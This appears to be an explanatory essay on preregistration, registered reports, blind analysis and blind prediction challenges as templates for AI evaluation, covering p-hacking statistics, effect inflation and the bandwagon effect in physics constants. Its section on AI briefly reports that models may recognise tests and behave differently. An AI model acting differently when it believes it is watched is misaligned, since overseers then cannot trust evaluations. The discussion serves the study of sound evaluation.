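# Preregistration, registered reports and blind analysis in other sciences as templates for AI

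## Deciding the test before seeing the answer: four practices and their vocabulary

Researchers in several sciences commit to a test before they know the result. Medical teams enter a trial in a public database before they enrol the first patient. Some journals accept a paper before the experiment is run. Particle physicists often complete an analysis with the answer hidden, and engineers sometimes withhold a measurement and invite rival teams to predict it. These practices developed largely separately, but they are all based on the premise that people who can see a result while choosing how to obtain it tend to favour some results over others, often without noticing.

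Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, deliberately produced a false positive. They had University of Pennsylvania undergraduates listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or "Kalimba", an instrumental piece that came with Windows 7. The students then gave their birth date and their father's age. According to the write-up, 20 students took part, and those who had heard the Beatles were younger, with an average age of 20.1 against 21.5 after adjustment for father's age. The difference was statistically significant. A song cannot change a birth date, but the participants were real, the statistical method was standard, and the write-up contained no false statement.

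It left out several facts. There were 34 students, and a third group had listened to "Hot Potato", a children's song by the Wiggles. The students had answered a dozen questions, including their political orientation, the square root of 100 and how much they would enjoy eating at a diner, so the researchers could have adjusted for many things other than father's age. They had also checked the results after every ten or so participants, without deciding beforehand when to stop. Without the adjustment, the average ages were 20.3 and 21.2, a smaller gap that chance could easily produce.

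Adjusting for father's age is defensible because, in groups this small, one group may happen to contain older students, and a father's age is a rough guide to his child's. But the short write-up would read the same whether the team chose father's age before the experiment or after trying the mother's age and the diner, so a reader cannot tell which happened. The result tests a prediction only if the team chose father's age beforehand. Otherwise, it describes a pattern that the data had suggested.

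Asking the researchers may not settle the matter either. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) point to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after it has happened. They imagine a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment "will improve health", measures five health outcomes, sees a benefit on one, and then decides, perhaps quite sincerely, that this outcome was the most relevant to the prediction all along.

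### The statistical vocabulary

A *null hypothesis* is the assumption that there is nothing to find, in this case that the song has no relation to the listener's age. A *p-value* measures how incompatible the data are with such an assumption. *The ASA Statement on p values* (2016) informally defines it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be at least as extreme as the one observed. The Beatles study's p-value of .040 means that if the song made no difference, and if this was the only analysis the team would ever have run, a gap at least as large as the one observed would turn up about four times in a hundred. The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, since the null hypothesis in the Beatles study is certainly true even though p = .040.

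Researchers treat a result with p below .05 as *statistically significant* and reject the null hypothesis, but the threshold is only a convention. In their introduction to the American Statistical Association's statement on p-values, Wasserstein and Lazar recall the statistician George Cobb's remark that colleges teach .05 because journals use it, and that people use it because they learned it in college.

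A *false positive* is a reported effect where there is none. When there is nothing to find, a single test fixed beforehand produces one about 5% of the time. Running more tests raises the chance of getting at least one, so, as Nosek and colleagues stress, a p-value below .05 is weaker evidence if it came from one of 20 or 2,000 tests than if it came from the only test. Simmons and colleagues coined the term *researcher degrees of freedom* for the defensible choices that multiply the tests, such as whether to collect more data, whom to exclude, which groups to compare and what to adjust for. *P-hacking* is trying analyses until one is significant and reporting that one. It doesn't require intent to deceive, because a researcher who hopes for a result and faces an ambiguous choice will usually find good reasons for the option that produces it.

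*Effect size* is how large a difference or relationship is. It is separate from significance, since even a trivial difference can be significant in a huge study. But if researchers report only significant results from small studies, the published effects come out too large, because they come mostly from samples in which chance pushed the difference upwards. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study will give a significant result when a real effect of a given size exists, and it grows with the number of observations. The Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports* explains that low power makes a study more likely to miss a true effect. It also makes any positive result less likely to be real, because true discoveries become rarer while the rate of false positives stays the same.

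A *confirmatory* analysis is planned in advance to test a specific hypothesis, while an *exploratory* analysis looks through the data for patterns nobody had specified. Science needs both, but presenting exploratory analysis as confirmatory is harmful, a practice known as HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known"). The confirmatory label can also blur the difference between planning an analysis and predicting its outcome. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses*, a reply to Nosek and colleagues, argues that advocates of preregistration conflate the two. A researcher could predict in writing that listening to the Beatles makes people younger and still be free to adjust for any variable, or could commit to adjusting for father's age without predicting which group will be younger. The analysis plan limits false positives, while the directional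 prediction allows the results to count against the theory.

### Three separate problems

Choosing among analyses is the problem in the Beatles study, and a sufficiently detailed plan would have prevented it.

Leaving results unpublished can also mislead readers, even if every researcher analyses the data faultlessly. Suppose twenty laboratories each run the song experiment with one analysis fixed beforehand. On average, one of them will get p below .05. If journals publish that result and the other nineteen go unpublished, the literature contains a false positive even though nobody p-hacked. *Publication bias* is the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often than other studies. Simmons and colleagues proposed that authors disclose all their measures, conditions and exclusions, but conceded that this cannot reveal whole experiments that were never published.

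Researchers can also steer a measurement towards an expected value. A physicist measuring a constant of nature has no null hypothesis to reject, but usually expects a particular number from theory or earlier experiments. Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, gives the example of selection rules, or "cuts", which physicists use to decide which recorded events to keep. Often many cuts are equally good but give slightly different results, so a physicist who watches the result while setting the cut can nudge it towards the expected value. A team can also bias the result by hunting for mistakes as long as the answer looks wrong and publishing once it looks right. While p-hacking favours positive and novel results, this bias can make results too conventional. Physicists normally estimate each source of error and include it in the stated uncertainty, but Klein and Roodman, in *Blind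 Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, point out that nobody can estimate the size of this one, so the only remedy is to prevent it.

### The four practices

Two of the practices are forms of *preregistration*, which is a dated, unalterable record of hypotheses, methods and analysis made before the results are known. The idea goes back at least to 1878, when the logician Charles Peirce wrote that a researcher should pose the hypothesis as a question before making the observations that will test it.

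A *trial registry* is a public database in which researchers enter clinical trials before they enrol participants. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) recommends that journals consider a trial for publication only if its investigators registered it by the time the first patient consented. ICMJE's *L. Clinical Trials* requires 24 items of information, in a registry that anyone can search for free. The committee says registration should prevent selective publication and selective reporting, among other problems, and that registering later, such as when submitting the manuscript, serves none of its purposes. The required items include the main outcomes but not a full analysis plan, so researchers can still have choices to make about the analysis after registering a trial.

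A *registered report* is a journal article that the journal promises to publish after reviewers assess its plan, before the results exist or are known. This promise distinguishes it from ordinary preregistration. Under the Center for Open Science's minimum rules, the journal can withdraw the promise for failures such as departing from the plan, but not because of the results. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports*, date the modern format to proposals at two journals in 2012, but they also found a forerunner at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which had launched such a format by 1976 and ran it for 17 years.

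In a *blind analysis*, researchers complete their analysis while the result is hidden from them. In the early 1930s the physicist Frank Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and the calculation required the exact angle between the electron source and the detector. He asked his machinist to make the angle near, but not exactly, 340 degrees, and he did not measure it until he had finished everything else. Until then he could refine his corrections without knowing which way they moved the answer. *Unblinding* means revealing the hidden result once criteria set in advance are met. Blind analysis differs from a double-blind clinical trial, which hides treatment assignments from patients and clinicians. In psychology, according to *Flexible Yet Fair*, blind analysis takes at least two people, one to disguise the data and another to design the analysis.

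In a *blind prediction challenge*, several teams predict a measurement that the organisers withhold. In 2000 the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory put a research wind turbine, 10 metres in diameter, into a NASA wind tunnel. *NREL Unsteady Aerodynamics Experiment in the NASA-Ames Wind Tunnel* (Simms, Schreck and colleagues, 2001) reports that the laboratory then gave 30 experts from 18 organisations the same detailed description of the turbine and asked them to predict its loads and performance in 20 cases. The experts saw the measurements only after submitting their predictions. The laboratory deliberately let them choose their own inputs, so the exercise tested the modellers' judgement as well as the software.

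| Practice | Fixed in advance | Hidden | From whom | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial registry | The trial's existence, treatments and main outcomes | Nothing; the results do not exist yet | Nobody | Does not apply |
| Registered report | Question, methods, analysis plan, and the journal's promise to publish | The results | Reviewers and editors, and normally the authors | After the journal has accepted the plan |
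| Blind analysis | The whole procedure, by the time of unblinding | The result, or a number needed to compute it | The analysts | The procedure meets the criteria for unblinding |
| Blind prediction challenge | Each team's predictions | The measurement | The predicting teams | The teams have submitted |

The practices do not substitute for one another. Unlike blind analysis, a registry leaves a public record of trials that never reach a journal. A registered report addresses both publication bias and the choice among analyses, but it requires researchers to settle the plan before anyone has seen what the data look like. That is a serious drawback in a long physics measurement, where analysts find many corrections only as they work. Blind analysis is better suited to such measurements because analysts can keep learning from the data. But it solves "one and only one problem", in Klein and Roodman's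 words, and a badly calibrated detector gives a wrong answer whether or not the analysis is blind. A prediction challenge lets teams choose among their models however they like, as long as they choose without seeing the answer.

### Why the question arises for AI

Before releasing a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, a company has to judge how the model will behave in conditions that no test fully reproduces. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes why this is difficult. Designers tend to choose test prompts with known faults in mind, and the prompts may miss kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought of. Models can also increasingly tell when they are being tested, which may change what they do.

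Researchers who study model behaviour also have many analyses to choose from. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested language models for anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls a later estimate towards it. The test covered 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other settings. Some combinations showed the human-like effect, some showed none and some showed the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that happened to agree and present their agreement as a robustness check. Economists who use language models as experimental subjects have argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes thirty seconds. Vaccaro concludes the opposite, and the anchoring result supports her. The expense of recruiting human participants discourages researchers from trying everything, but model experiments lack that restraint,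 and discarded runs leave no trace in the published paper.

A prediction of how often a model will misbehave can turn out wrong if it is written down before release, whereas an explanation written afterwards is made to fit what happened. OpenAI registered predictions of how often 20 kinds of undesired behaviour would occur once its GPT-5.4 Thinking model was in use, then compared them with what happened. These are *outcome-blinded predictions*, which are fixed before the people making them look at the outcome, even if it already exists. They can also be compared with a *naive baseline*, a simple prediction such as "no change from the last model", which a method must beat to be worth using. OpenAI applied the same method retrospectively to earlier GPT-5 models. For those, readers have to rely on OpenAI's account of which choices it made before it knew the outcome.

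## How flexible analysis produces false positives: calculations and simulations

When there is nothing to find, a single test at the 5% threshold correctly comes up empty 95% of the time. Two independent tests both come up empty with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and for k tests the probability is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times. The remainder is the chance of at least one false positive. If α (alpha) is the threshold, that chance is

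1 − (1 − α)^k

With α at 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 14% for three independent tests, 23% for five, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. Even with a much stricter threshold, the problem returns when there are enough tests. *Blind Analyses* (2010), a talk by the physicist Scott Oser, gives the example of 199 useless drugs, each tested at a threshold of 0.1%. The chance that at least one appears to work is 18%.

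The formula assumes that the tests are independent, which analyses of the same data rarely are. For two tests, the chance that at least one is significant equals the sum of their separate chances minus the chance that both are. If the tests are independent, that is 5% + 5% − 0.25%, or 9.75%. If they always agree, both are significant 5% of the time, so the chance is 5% + 5% − 5%, or 5%, and the second test adds no risk.

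Correlated analyses usually fall between these extremes. Ulrich and Miller (2020), in *Questionable research practices may have little effect on replicability*, give the example of ten outcome measures with correlations of 0.2, which produce at least one false positive 34% of the time, compared with 40% for independent measures. The difference is much larger when the analyses are nearly identical. Stefan and Schönbrodt (2023), in *Big little lies*, simulated a researcher who compares the same two groups with seven alternative statistical tests and picks a significant one. The false positive rate was about 7.5%, compared with 30% for seven independent tests. Switching to a different outcome or subgroup therefore raises the false positive rate more than switching between similar tests of the same data.

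### Simulating a flexible researcher

Researchers' analysis choices overlap in ways that make exact formulas unwieldy, so Simmons and colleagues used simulations. For each scenario, they generated 15,000 random datasets with no real effect, usually starting with two groups of 20 observations, and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant.

| Choice left open | What the simulated researcher could do | False positives |
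|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Test either of two outcomes, correlated at 0.5, or their average | 9.5% |
| Sample size | Test at 20 per group and, if the result is not significant, add 10 per group and test again | 7.7% |
| Adjustment | Ignore gender, adjust for it, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Conditions | Run three conditions, then compare any two or look for a trend across all three | 12.6% |
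| Outcome and sample size | Both of these choices | 14.4% |
| Outcome, sample size and adjustment | All three of these choices | 30.9% |
| All four | Every choice above | 60.7% |

No single choice raises the false-positive rate much beyond about double the nominal rate. Combining choices raises it more, because the options multiply. For example, three ways to measure the outcome at two sample sizes make six tests. Even at a threshold of 1%, a researcher who used all four choices would get a false positive 21.5% of the time.

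Simmons and colleagues also examined peeking, which many of their colleagues believed was harmless. A researcher who starts with 10 people per group, tests after adding each new person to both groups, and stops at 50 per group gets a false positive 22% of the time. If the 41 tests were independent, the rate would be 88%, but it is lower because each test uses nearly the same data as the one before. Lakens (2019) points out in *The Value of Preregistration for Psychological Science* that without a limit on the sample size, the researcher would always get a false positive eventually.

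Physicists have the same problem when they set "cuts", the rules for selecting data. Oser described a hypothetical student who is looking for a new particle and has ten cuts to set. In theory each cut should be about 0.9, so the student tries values between 0.88 and 0.92 and keeps the ones that make the signal strongest. Oser ran this procedure on 1,000 simulated data sets that contained no particle, and it raised the chance of a "three-sigma" result, one at least three standard errors from zero, from 0.2% to 4.5%.

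These figures show how large the distortion could be if researchers behaved as the simulation assumes, not how large it is in practice. The 61% applies only when there is no effect to find and the researcher is willing to use all four choices if fewer don't produce a significant result. *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (2022) notes that many later articles nevertheless cited Simmons and colleagues as evidence of a high rate of false positives in the psychological literature. The true rate could be lower, because few researchers may exhaust their options, or higher, because real studies offer options that the simulation left out. Simmons and colleagues cite a survey in which about 70% of behavioural scientists admitted to deciding when to stop collecting data by looking at interim results, but that figure does not show how often they did this or how many times they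 looked in each study.

Stefan and Schönbrodt simulated twelve kinds of p-hacking and found false positive rates from barely above 5%, for rounding a p-value of 0.051 down, to about 40%, for choosing among ten uncorrelated outcomes. Their results depended heavily on how persistent they assumed the researcher to be, and they make no claim about how many researchers knowingly p-hack. Large samples offer little protection when there is no effect, a finding that is less sensitive to such assumptions. A researcher with 300 people per group can find a subgroup with a significant result by chance about as easily as one with 30.

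### How a single analysis can mislead

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that flexible analysis can invalidate a p-value even when researchers ran only one analysis, as those accused of p-hacking often truthfully say they did. A p-value concerns all the data that chance could have produced, so it depends on what the researchers would have done with other data. If they would have chosen a different test for different data, the false positive rate is no longer guaranteed to stay at 5%.

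Suppose a treatment has no effect, and a researcher studies it in equal numbers of men and women. She plots the data, sees a wider gap between treated and untreated people among the men, thinks of a good reason why men would respond more strongly, and runs one test, on the men. If the data are equally spread in both sexes, the wider gap also has the smaller p-value. Her single test is therefore significant whenever either possible test would have been, which is 9.75% of the time. Her false positive rate is the same as if she had run both tests and reported only the one with the smaller p-value.

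Gelman and Loken illustrate the argument with two papers published in the same psychology journal in 2013. Beall and Tracy reported that women were more likely to wear red or pink when most fertile, comparing days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle with all other days. Durante, Arsena and Griskevicius, who studied voting intentions, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25 and left out the rest. If the early days had not fit Beall and Tracy's pattern, they could have dropped them in good faith and cited the same literature. Beall and Tracy responded to such criticism by saying they had set out to test one specific hypothesis from earlier work. Gelman and Loken accept this, but observe that one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. For example, an effect for pink alone, or red alone, would also have fit the theory.

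The argument's weakness is that nobody can observe what a team would have done with other data. When two similar studies use different rules, flexibility is plausible, but the difference doesn't prove that either team would have switched rules if its data had been different. A dated plan removes this doubt if it is detailed enough to specify the same analysis whatever the data look like.

Gelman and Loken do not recommend planning every analysis in advance. They work largely with public data on elections and opinion that they already know well, and say that their most important hypotheses came from looking at data. For such work they prefer to analyse all the relevant comparisons together. Where new data are easy to collect, they suggest exploring first and then running a preregistered replication. Nosek, Spies and Motyl did this with an experiment on political attitudes and perception. Based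 on their first result, the replication had a better than 99% chance of reaching significance, but it gave p = .59.

### Why significant effects come out too large

Small studies that reach significance exaggerate effects even without p-hacking. Suppose, for example, that a treatment raises scores by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much individuals differ), and many teams each test it on two groups of 50 people, with one analysis fixed in advance.

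1. The difference between the two group averages has a standard error of √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2 standard deviations. The teams' estimates therefore form a bell curve centred on the true effect, 0.2, with a spread that also happens to be 0.2.
2. To be significant at 5%, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, and 1.96 × 0.2 = 0.39.
3. That threshold is (0.392 − 0.2) / 0.2 = 0.96 standard errors above the true effect. About 16.9% of a bell curve lies beyond that point. Another 0.15% of estimates are significant in the wrong direction, so power is about 17%.
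4. The average of the part beyond the threshold lies above the centre by the height of the standard bell curve at 0.96, divided by the area beyond it: 0.252 / 0.169 = 1.49 standard errors. The significant positive estimates therefore average 0.2 + 1.49 × 0.2, or about 0.5.

Readers who see only the significant positive results would think the treatment is two and a half times as effective as it is. None of those results could be close to the true effect, because the smallest possible one is 0.39. A new team that assumed the effect was 0.5 would calculate that repeating the study with 50 people per group had a 70% chance of success, when the real chance is still 17%.

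With 400 people per group, power rises to 81% and the significant positive estimates average 0.22, so most of the exaggeration disappears. Publishing every result would remove the exaggeration at any sample size, because all the estimates average 0.2. A fixed plan on its own would not help, since every team in the example already followed one. P-hacking adds to the exaggeration. In Stefan and Schönbrodt's simulations with no true effect, the successfully p-hacked estimates clustered well away from zero, particularly in small samples.

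### How many positive findings are true

The false positive rate is the share of tests that come out significant when there is no real effect. *Is N-Hacking Ever OK?*, a simulation study of adding data after a disappointing result, stresses that this differs from the probability that a significant result is false. That probability also depends on how many of the tested hypotheses are true and how often the studies detect the true ones.

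Let R be the prior odds, meaning the number of true hypotheses tested for every false one. Then

share of positive findings that are true = (R × power) / (R × power + α)

Ulrich and Miller cite estimates that about 10% of the effects tested in some areas of psychology are real, and a large survey that found median power in psychology to be about 36%. Out of 1,000 hypotheses, 100 would be true and 900 false, so R, the ratio of true to false hypotheses, is 1/9. Studies would detect 36 of the 100 true effects. With α at 5%, they would also produce 45 false positives from the other 900, so 36 of the 81 positive findings, or 44%, would be true.

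Now suppose that flexible analysis gives each researcher the equivalent of three independent tests. The effective α rises to 14.3%, which produces 128 false positives. The table compares the effect of a fixed plan that brings α back to 5% with the effects of changing power and prior odds.

| Situation | Effective α | Power | True positives | False positives | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
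| Flexible analysis, power assumed unchanged | 14.3% | 36% | 36 | 128 | 22% |
| Fixed plan | 5% | 36% | 36 | 45 | 44% |
| Fixed plan and larger samples | 5% | 80% | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| Fixed plan, half of all hypotheses true | 5% | 36% | 180 | 25 | 88% |

The plan doubles the share of positive findings that are true, but more than half are still false. The false positives in that row occur because the field tests mostly false ideas with small samples, not because anyone cheated or deviated from a plan.

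The first row also overstates the harm of flexible analysis. Ulrich and Miller point out that researchers who make several attempts at significance also detect real effects more often. Three independent attempts raise power from 36% to 74%, which gives 74 true positives alongside the 128 false ones, so 37% of positive findings would be true. On these assumptions, a fixed plan raises that share only to 44%. Ulrich and Miller conclude that the proportion of true hypotheses affects replication rates far more than p-hacking does. However, their model only considers whether a result is significant, so a p-hacked study of a real effect counts as a true positive even if it reports an effect several times too large.

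### The dispute over what a plan is for

Preregistering an analysis does not change a study's power or the prior odds that its hypothesis is true, so its defenders must justify it on other grounds. The psychologist Lakens argues that the reason to write a plan down is to let other people judge how severe the test was. Avoiding bias is not reason enough, in his view, because researchers could do that by making a mental note of the analysis and sticking to it.

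In the philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of *severity*, a claim has passed a severe test if it would very probably have failed had it been false. One test at α = 0.05 gives a severity of at least 95%. If the researcher ran three independent tests and reported only the significant one, severity falls to 86%, and without a preregistered plan readers may never learn about the other two.

*Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (Mayo, 2026) adds that severity also explains when searching through data is harmless. Mayo once worked out what kind of car had dented her 1976 Camaro by looking for a tail fin that fitted the dent. The same data suggested and tested the hypothesis, but the wrong kind of fin was very unlikely to fit. Similarly, if a DNA test has a one-in-a-billion chance of falsely matching any given person, the multiple-testing formula gives only a 0.1%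 chance of any false match in a database of a million innocent people.

A plan therefore gives readers information that they still have to judge. Lakens imagines a team that registers a straight-line relationship, fails to find it, and reports a curve instead. A reviewer who has found the same curve in unpublished data may reasonably consider it well tested. The reviewer changes his mind after obtaining the raw data and discovering that only one of eight ways of calculating the outcome makes the curve significant.

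This defence assumes that error rates matter to the strength of evidence. Many Bayesian statisticians accept the *likelihood principle*, under which the evidence depends on the data observed and not on when the researcher intended to stop collecting them. Mayo replies that peeking still makes researchers more likely to be misled. Bayesian methods don't make selective reporting safe. Bayes factors measure how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, and when Stefan and Schönbrodt p-hacked pure noise in small samples, the Bayes factors tended to show weak evidence for an effect. A Bayesian can reply that the analysis should have included all the outcomes, but readers can only insist on that if they know the outcomes exist.

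#### Weak theories

Szollosi and colleagues (2020), in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, argue that the usefulness of a statistical test depends on how well the statistical model matches the theory, and that preregistering a plan does little when the match is poor. They also see little reason to expect that preregistration will lead researchers to better theories. Donkin and Szollosi, in *Unpacking the Disagreement*, go further and say it doesn't matter whether an explanation came before or after the data. If the explanation has implications beyond the facts it was invented to explain, existing observations can test those implications.

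Much of this is right. A preregistered Beatles experiment would still produce a false positive one time in twenty, and nobody should then believe the song made people younger. Observations can also support an explanation invented after the results are known, as long as those observations did not shape it.

A preregistered plan is most useful when a theory is too vague to dictate which comparison to make. The theory behind the study of red and pink shirts, for example, allowed several colours and several definitions of fertile days. Lakens (2025) quotes Szollosi and colleagues as saying that statistical problems become irrelevant because "theories, not random selection, dictate what comparisons are necessary", but that holds only for theories precise enough to do so. Their objection does succeed against treating preregistration as a mark of good science, though Lakens does not treat it that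 way either.

#### Wrong models

Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, want reformers to prove their claims mathematically and state the conditions under which those claims hold. Like Mayo, they reject the blanket rule that researchers must never use data twice. They also show that a false result can replicate almost perfectly. In one simulation, the true slope of a line was 20, but a standard regression that ignored measurement error gave a 95% confidence interval of about 8 to 12. The correct model gave an interval of 19.9 to 20.2.

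A team that registered the standard regression would get the wrong answer every time, even if it followed its plan exactly. The calculations earlier in this section have the same limitation, because a fixed plan keeps α at 5% only if the model's assumptions are roughly correct. This is a strong objection to treating preregistered or replicated results as true. Hidden choices are still a problem, though, because trying several wrong models and reporting the most striking result would add a further error.

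#### Which tests count, and what happens when plans change

Rubin (2024), in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy*, questions whether unreported tests matter. Lakens and others have appealed to the philosopher Karl Popper, but Popper measured severity by how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than on background knowledge alone. A researcher's private reasons for picking the hypothesis do not affect that ratio. Rubin applies similar reasoning to error rates. If a paper draws a conclusion about one null hypothesis from one test, k is 1 and the error rate is 5%, however many other hypotheses the researcher tested.

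Rubin is right that k depends on the conclusion being drawn. Testing a second drug does not make a false positive about the first more likely. But readers see a selected sample of conclusions. If a researcher tests twenty useless drugs and reports only those that seem to work, every reported result is false, even though each test has only a 5% error rate. In the Beatles experiment, the adjustments all addressed the same question, whether the song had an effect, and each gave the team another chance to find one.

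In the other argument, Rubin accepts Mayo's definition of severity. Researchers commonly allow themselves to depart from a plan for good reason. For example, they may switch to Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spread, when one group turns out to be more variable than the other. Nobody can list all the departures that other samples would have prompted, so k is unknown, and Rubin concludes that such a plan makes severity no more transparent than having no plan.

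A study that deviates from its plan, even for good reasons, can no longer claim a false-positive rate of exactly 5%, but the maximum rate is known for some deviations. Stefan and Schönbrodt found that choosing whichever of seven alternative tests was significant produced false positives only about 7.5% of the time. The seven included the ordinary t-test and Welch's version, so choosing between those two on the basis of unequal spread cannot produce a higher rate under the same conditions. Replacing the main outcome could raise the rate far more, and a reader who has the plan can see which of these changes was made.

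## The record of past measurements: published values that follow earlier ones

Scientists who measure a constant of nature usually know the values earlier teams published. The *bandwagon effect* is the tendency of new measurements to agree with earlier published values more closely than their errors warrant. Physicists and astronomers have looked for it in old measurements, which for some constants go back more than a century.

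### How independent measurements should scatter

A physicist reports a measurement with an error bar, normally one standard error. The error bar should cover random errors, which average out over many readings, and systematic errors, which push every reading the same way. If the error bars are right and the measurements are independent, about 68% of published values should lie within one error bar of the true value and about 95% within two. The publication date should make no difference, except that error bars shrink as instruments improve.

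A series of measurements looks suspect if values published within a few years of each other agree more closely than their error bars imply, or if later values settle at a new level that differs from the earlier values by many times the earlier error bars.

The usual test for too little scatter is χ² (chi-squared). To calculate it, one divides each measurement's distance from the average by its error bar, squares the result, and adds up the squares. The total should be close to the number of *degrees of freedom*, which here is the number of measurements minus one, because the average is calculated from the same data.

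Roodman's example is a set of measurements comparing the lifetimes of B mesons, which are short-lived particles. With 13 degrees of freedom, χ² should be about 13, give or take 5, but it was 4.5. Chance would produce agreement this close or closer only 1.5% of the time. Roodman considers the set suspicious but draws no conclusion about any single measurement.

Even for the whole set, the evidence is weaker than the 1.5% probability suggests. Particle physicists average hundreds of quantities, and among just 46 sets of honest measurements, the chance that at least one would agree this closely is about 50%. Klein and Roodman mention another example that physicists often cite, a fit to solar neutrino data with χ² = 70.2 for 81 degrees of freedom. A value that low occurs by chance about one time in five.

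The test also assumes that the teams' errors are independent. Suppose each team's error bar is 10 units, combining 8 from a calibration they all use and 6 from the team's own equipment (independent errors add as squares, and 64 + 36 = 100). A mistake in the calibration moves all the values together, so they scatter around their average by only 6 units. With 13 degrees of freedom, χ² would then average 13 × 0.36, or 4.7, even if no team had steered its result toward earlier values. Overestimated errors also lower χ². If the B-meson error bars were 15% too large, correcting them would raise χ² to about 6, and chance would produce agreement that close about 5% of the time.

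### Constants that jumped

In 1915 Albert Einstein and Wander de Haas measured the electron's *g-factor*, which relates its magnetism to its angular momentum. They expected a value of 1 and got 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is about 2, nearly ten of their error bars away. According to Jeng, in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, Samuel Barnett had independently obtained 2.0 and 2.3. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, Barnett repeated his experiments, reported values between 1.1 and 1.4, and said that 1.0 was within his errors. De Haas made three more measurements, in 1915 and 1923, and got 1.2, 1.11 and 1.55, while other groups were finding values closer to 2. A shared flaw in method does not easily explain Barnett's lower values, because he had found roughly the right value before he heard of the other result.

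Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* lists the main measurements of the speed of light from before and after the measured value jumped in the late 1940s. The last column compares them with the modern value of 299,792.458 km/s.

| Year | Experimenters and method | Speed (km/s) | Distance from modern value, in error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1935 | Michelson, Pease and Pearson, rotating mirror | 299,774 ± 6 | 3.1 too low |
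| 1937 | Anderson, modulated light | 299,771 ± 15 | 1.4 too low |
| 1940 | Hüttel, modulated light | 299,771 ± 10 | 2.1 too low |
| 1941 | Anderson, modulated light | 299,776 ± 14 | 1.2 too low |
| 1947 | Essen, microwaves in a metal cylinder | 299,793 ± 9 | 0.1 too high |
| 1949 | Bergstrand, modulated light over several kilometres | 299,796 ± 2 | 1.8 too high |
| 1949 | Aslakson, radar | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | Less than 0.1 too low |
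| 1950 | Bergstrand, modulated light over several kilometres | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | 1.0 too high |

In 1942 the physicist Raymond Birge combined the measurements of the speed of light made so far and recommended 299,776 ± 4 km/s, which is too low by about four times the stated error. In 1957 he noted that eight results, from six investigators using four different methods, had agreed with each other about twice as well as their stated errors implied. He found it hard to believe that four methods would all have systematic errors of similar size in the same direction.

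People who needed the speed of light for other work helped to expose the mistake. Carl Aslakson was surveying with Shoran, an American radar system, and found that its distances did not match those from ground surveys. After checking the equipment, he calculated the speed of light that would make the distances agree and got 299,792.4 km/s. Mary Jane Camplair, in a separate analysis for the Army Map Service, got 299,792.3 km/s.

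Part of the jump comes from error bars that were too small. The 1935 experiment produced a sharp peak of readings with long tails, and Birge got ±6 by treating the tails as bad observations. Using the standard deviation of all the readings, 13.3, as the error bar would put the 1935 result less than one and a half error bars from the modern value. However, larger errors would make the close agreement among the early results even more surprising, so overconfidence alone cannot explain the record. The accepted value cannot jump again, because the speed of light is now fixed by definition (Robinson and Zyla, 2025, *Physical Constants*).

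Overconfidence is common in measurements of constants. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff examined 306 estimates of particle properties and found that 7% fell outside a 98% confidence interval, when only 2% should have. In seven other sets of measurements, the share outside ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. Jeng describes one exception in their work, the ratio between the absolute ohm and the ohm kept by the US National Bureau of Standards. Those results were so close to 1 that such agreement would occur by chance only once in 200 times. Experimenters had a theoretical value to expect for this ratio, which should equal 1 if all the calibrations are correct, but they have none for the speed of light.

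The published value of |η+−| also jumped in 1973. This quantity measures how strongly the decays of particles called kaons violate CP symmetry, a symmetry between matter and antimatter. Allan Franklin, a physicist who studies the history of experiments, plotted the published values in order and found that those from before 1973 differed systematically from later ones. The accepted value rose from about 0.00195 to about 0.0023, a discrepancy that Isaac puts at eight standard deviations.

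#### The Particle Data Group's history plots

The Particle Data Group, which compiles the standard reference values for particle physics, has published plots since 1975 showing how its values changed over time. Some values drift steadily in one direction. In the *Physics 403* lecture slides, BenZvi contrasts this drift with the random scatter one would expect and attributes the difference to the bandwagon effect. In 1980 the compilers wrote that there was "a germ of truth" in the old joke about the experimenter who fights the systematic errors until the answer agrees with previous experiments and then publishes.

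The plots are poor evidence, though, because most of their points are averages that share data. If an average combines ten equally precise measurements, adding an eleventh moves it only one eleventh of the way towards the new value. An early mistake therefore fades gradually, even if every later team works independently.

Klein and Roodman compared 83 measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron, with the published average at the time of each measurement. χ² was 131.2 for 83 degrees of freedom around those earlier averages, and 249.7 for about 82 around the final, more accurate values. The measurements were thus closer to the averages of their time than to the best later values. But even 131.2 is too high for the error bars to be correct, and a systematic error common to the techniques of a period could produce the same pattern. Klein and Roodman say the effect is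 not striking and acknowledge that their choice of quantities biased the sample.

### Distances to the Large Magellanic Cloud

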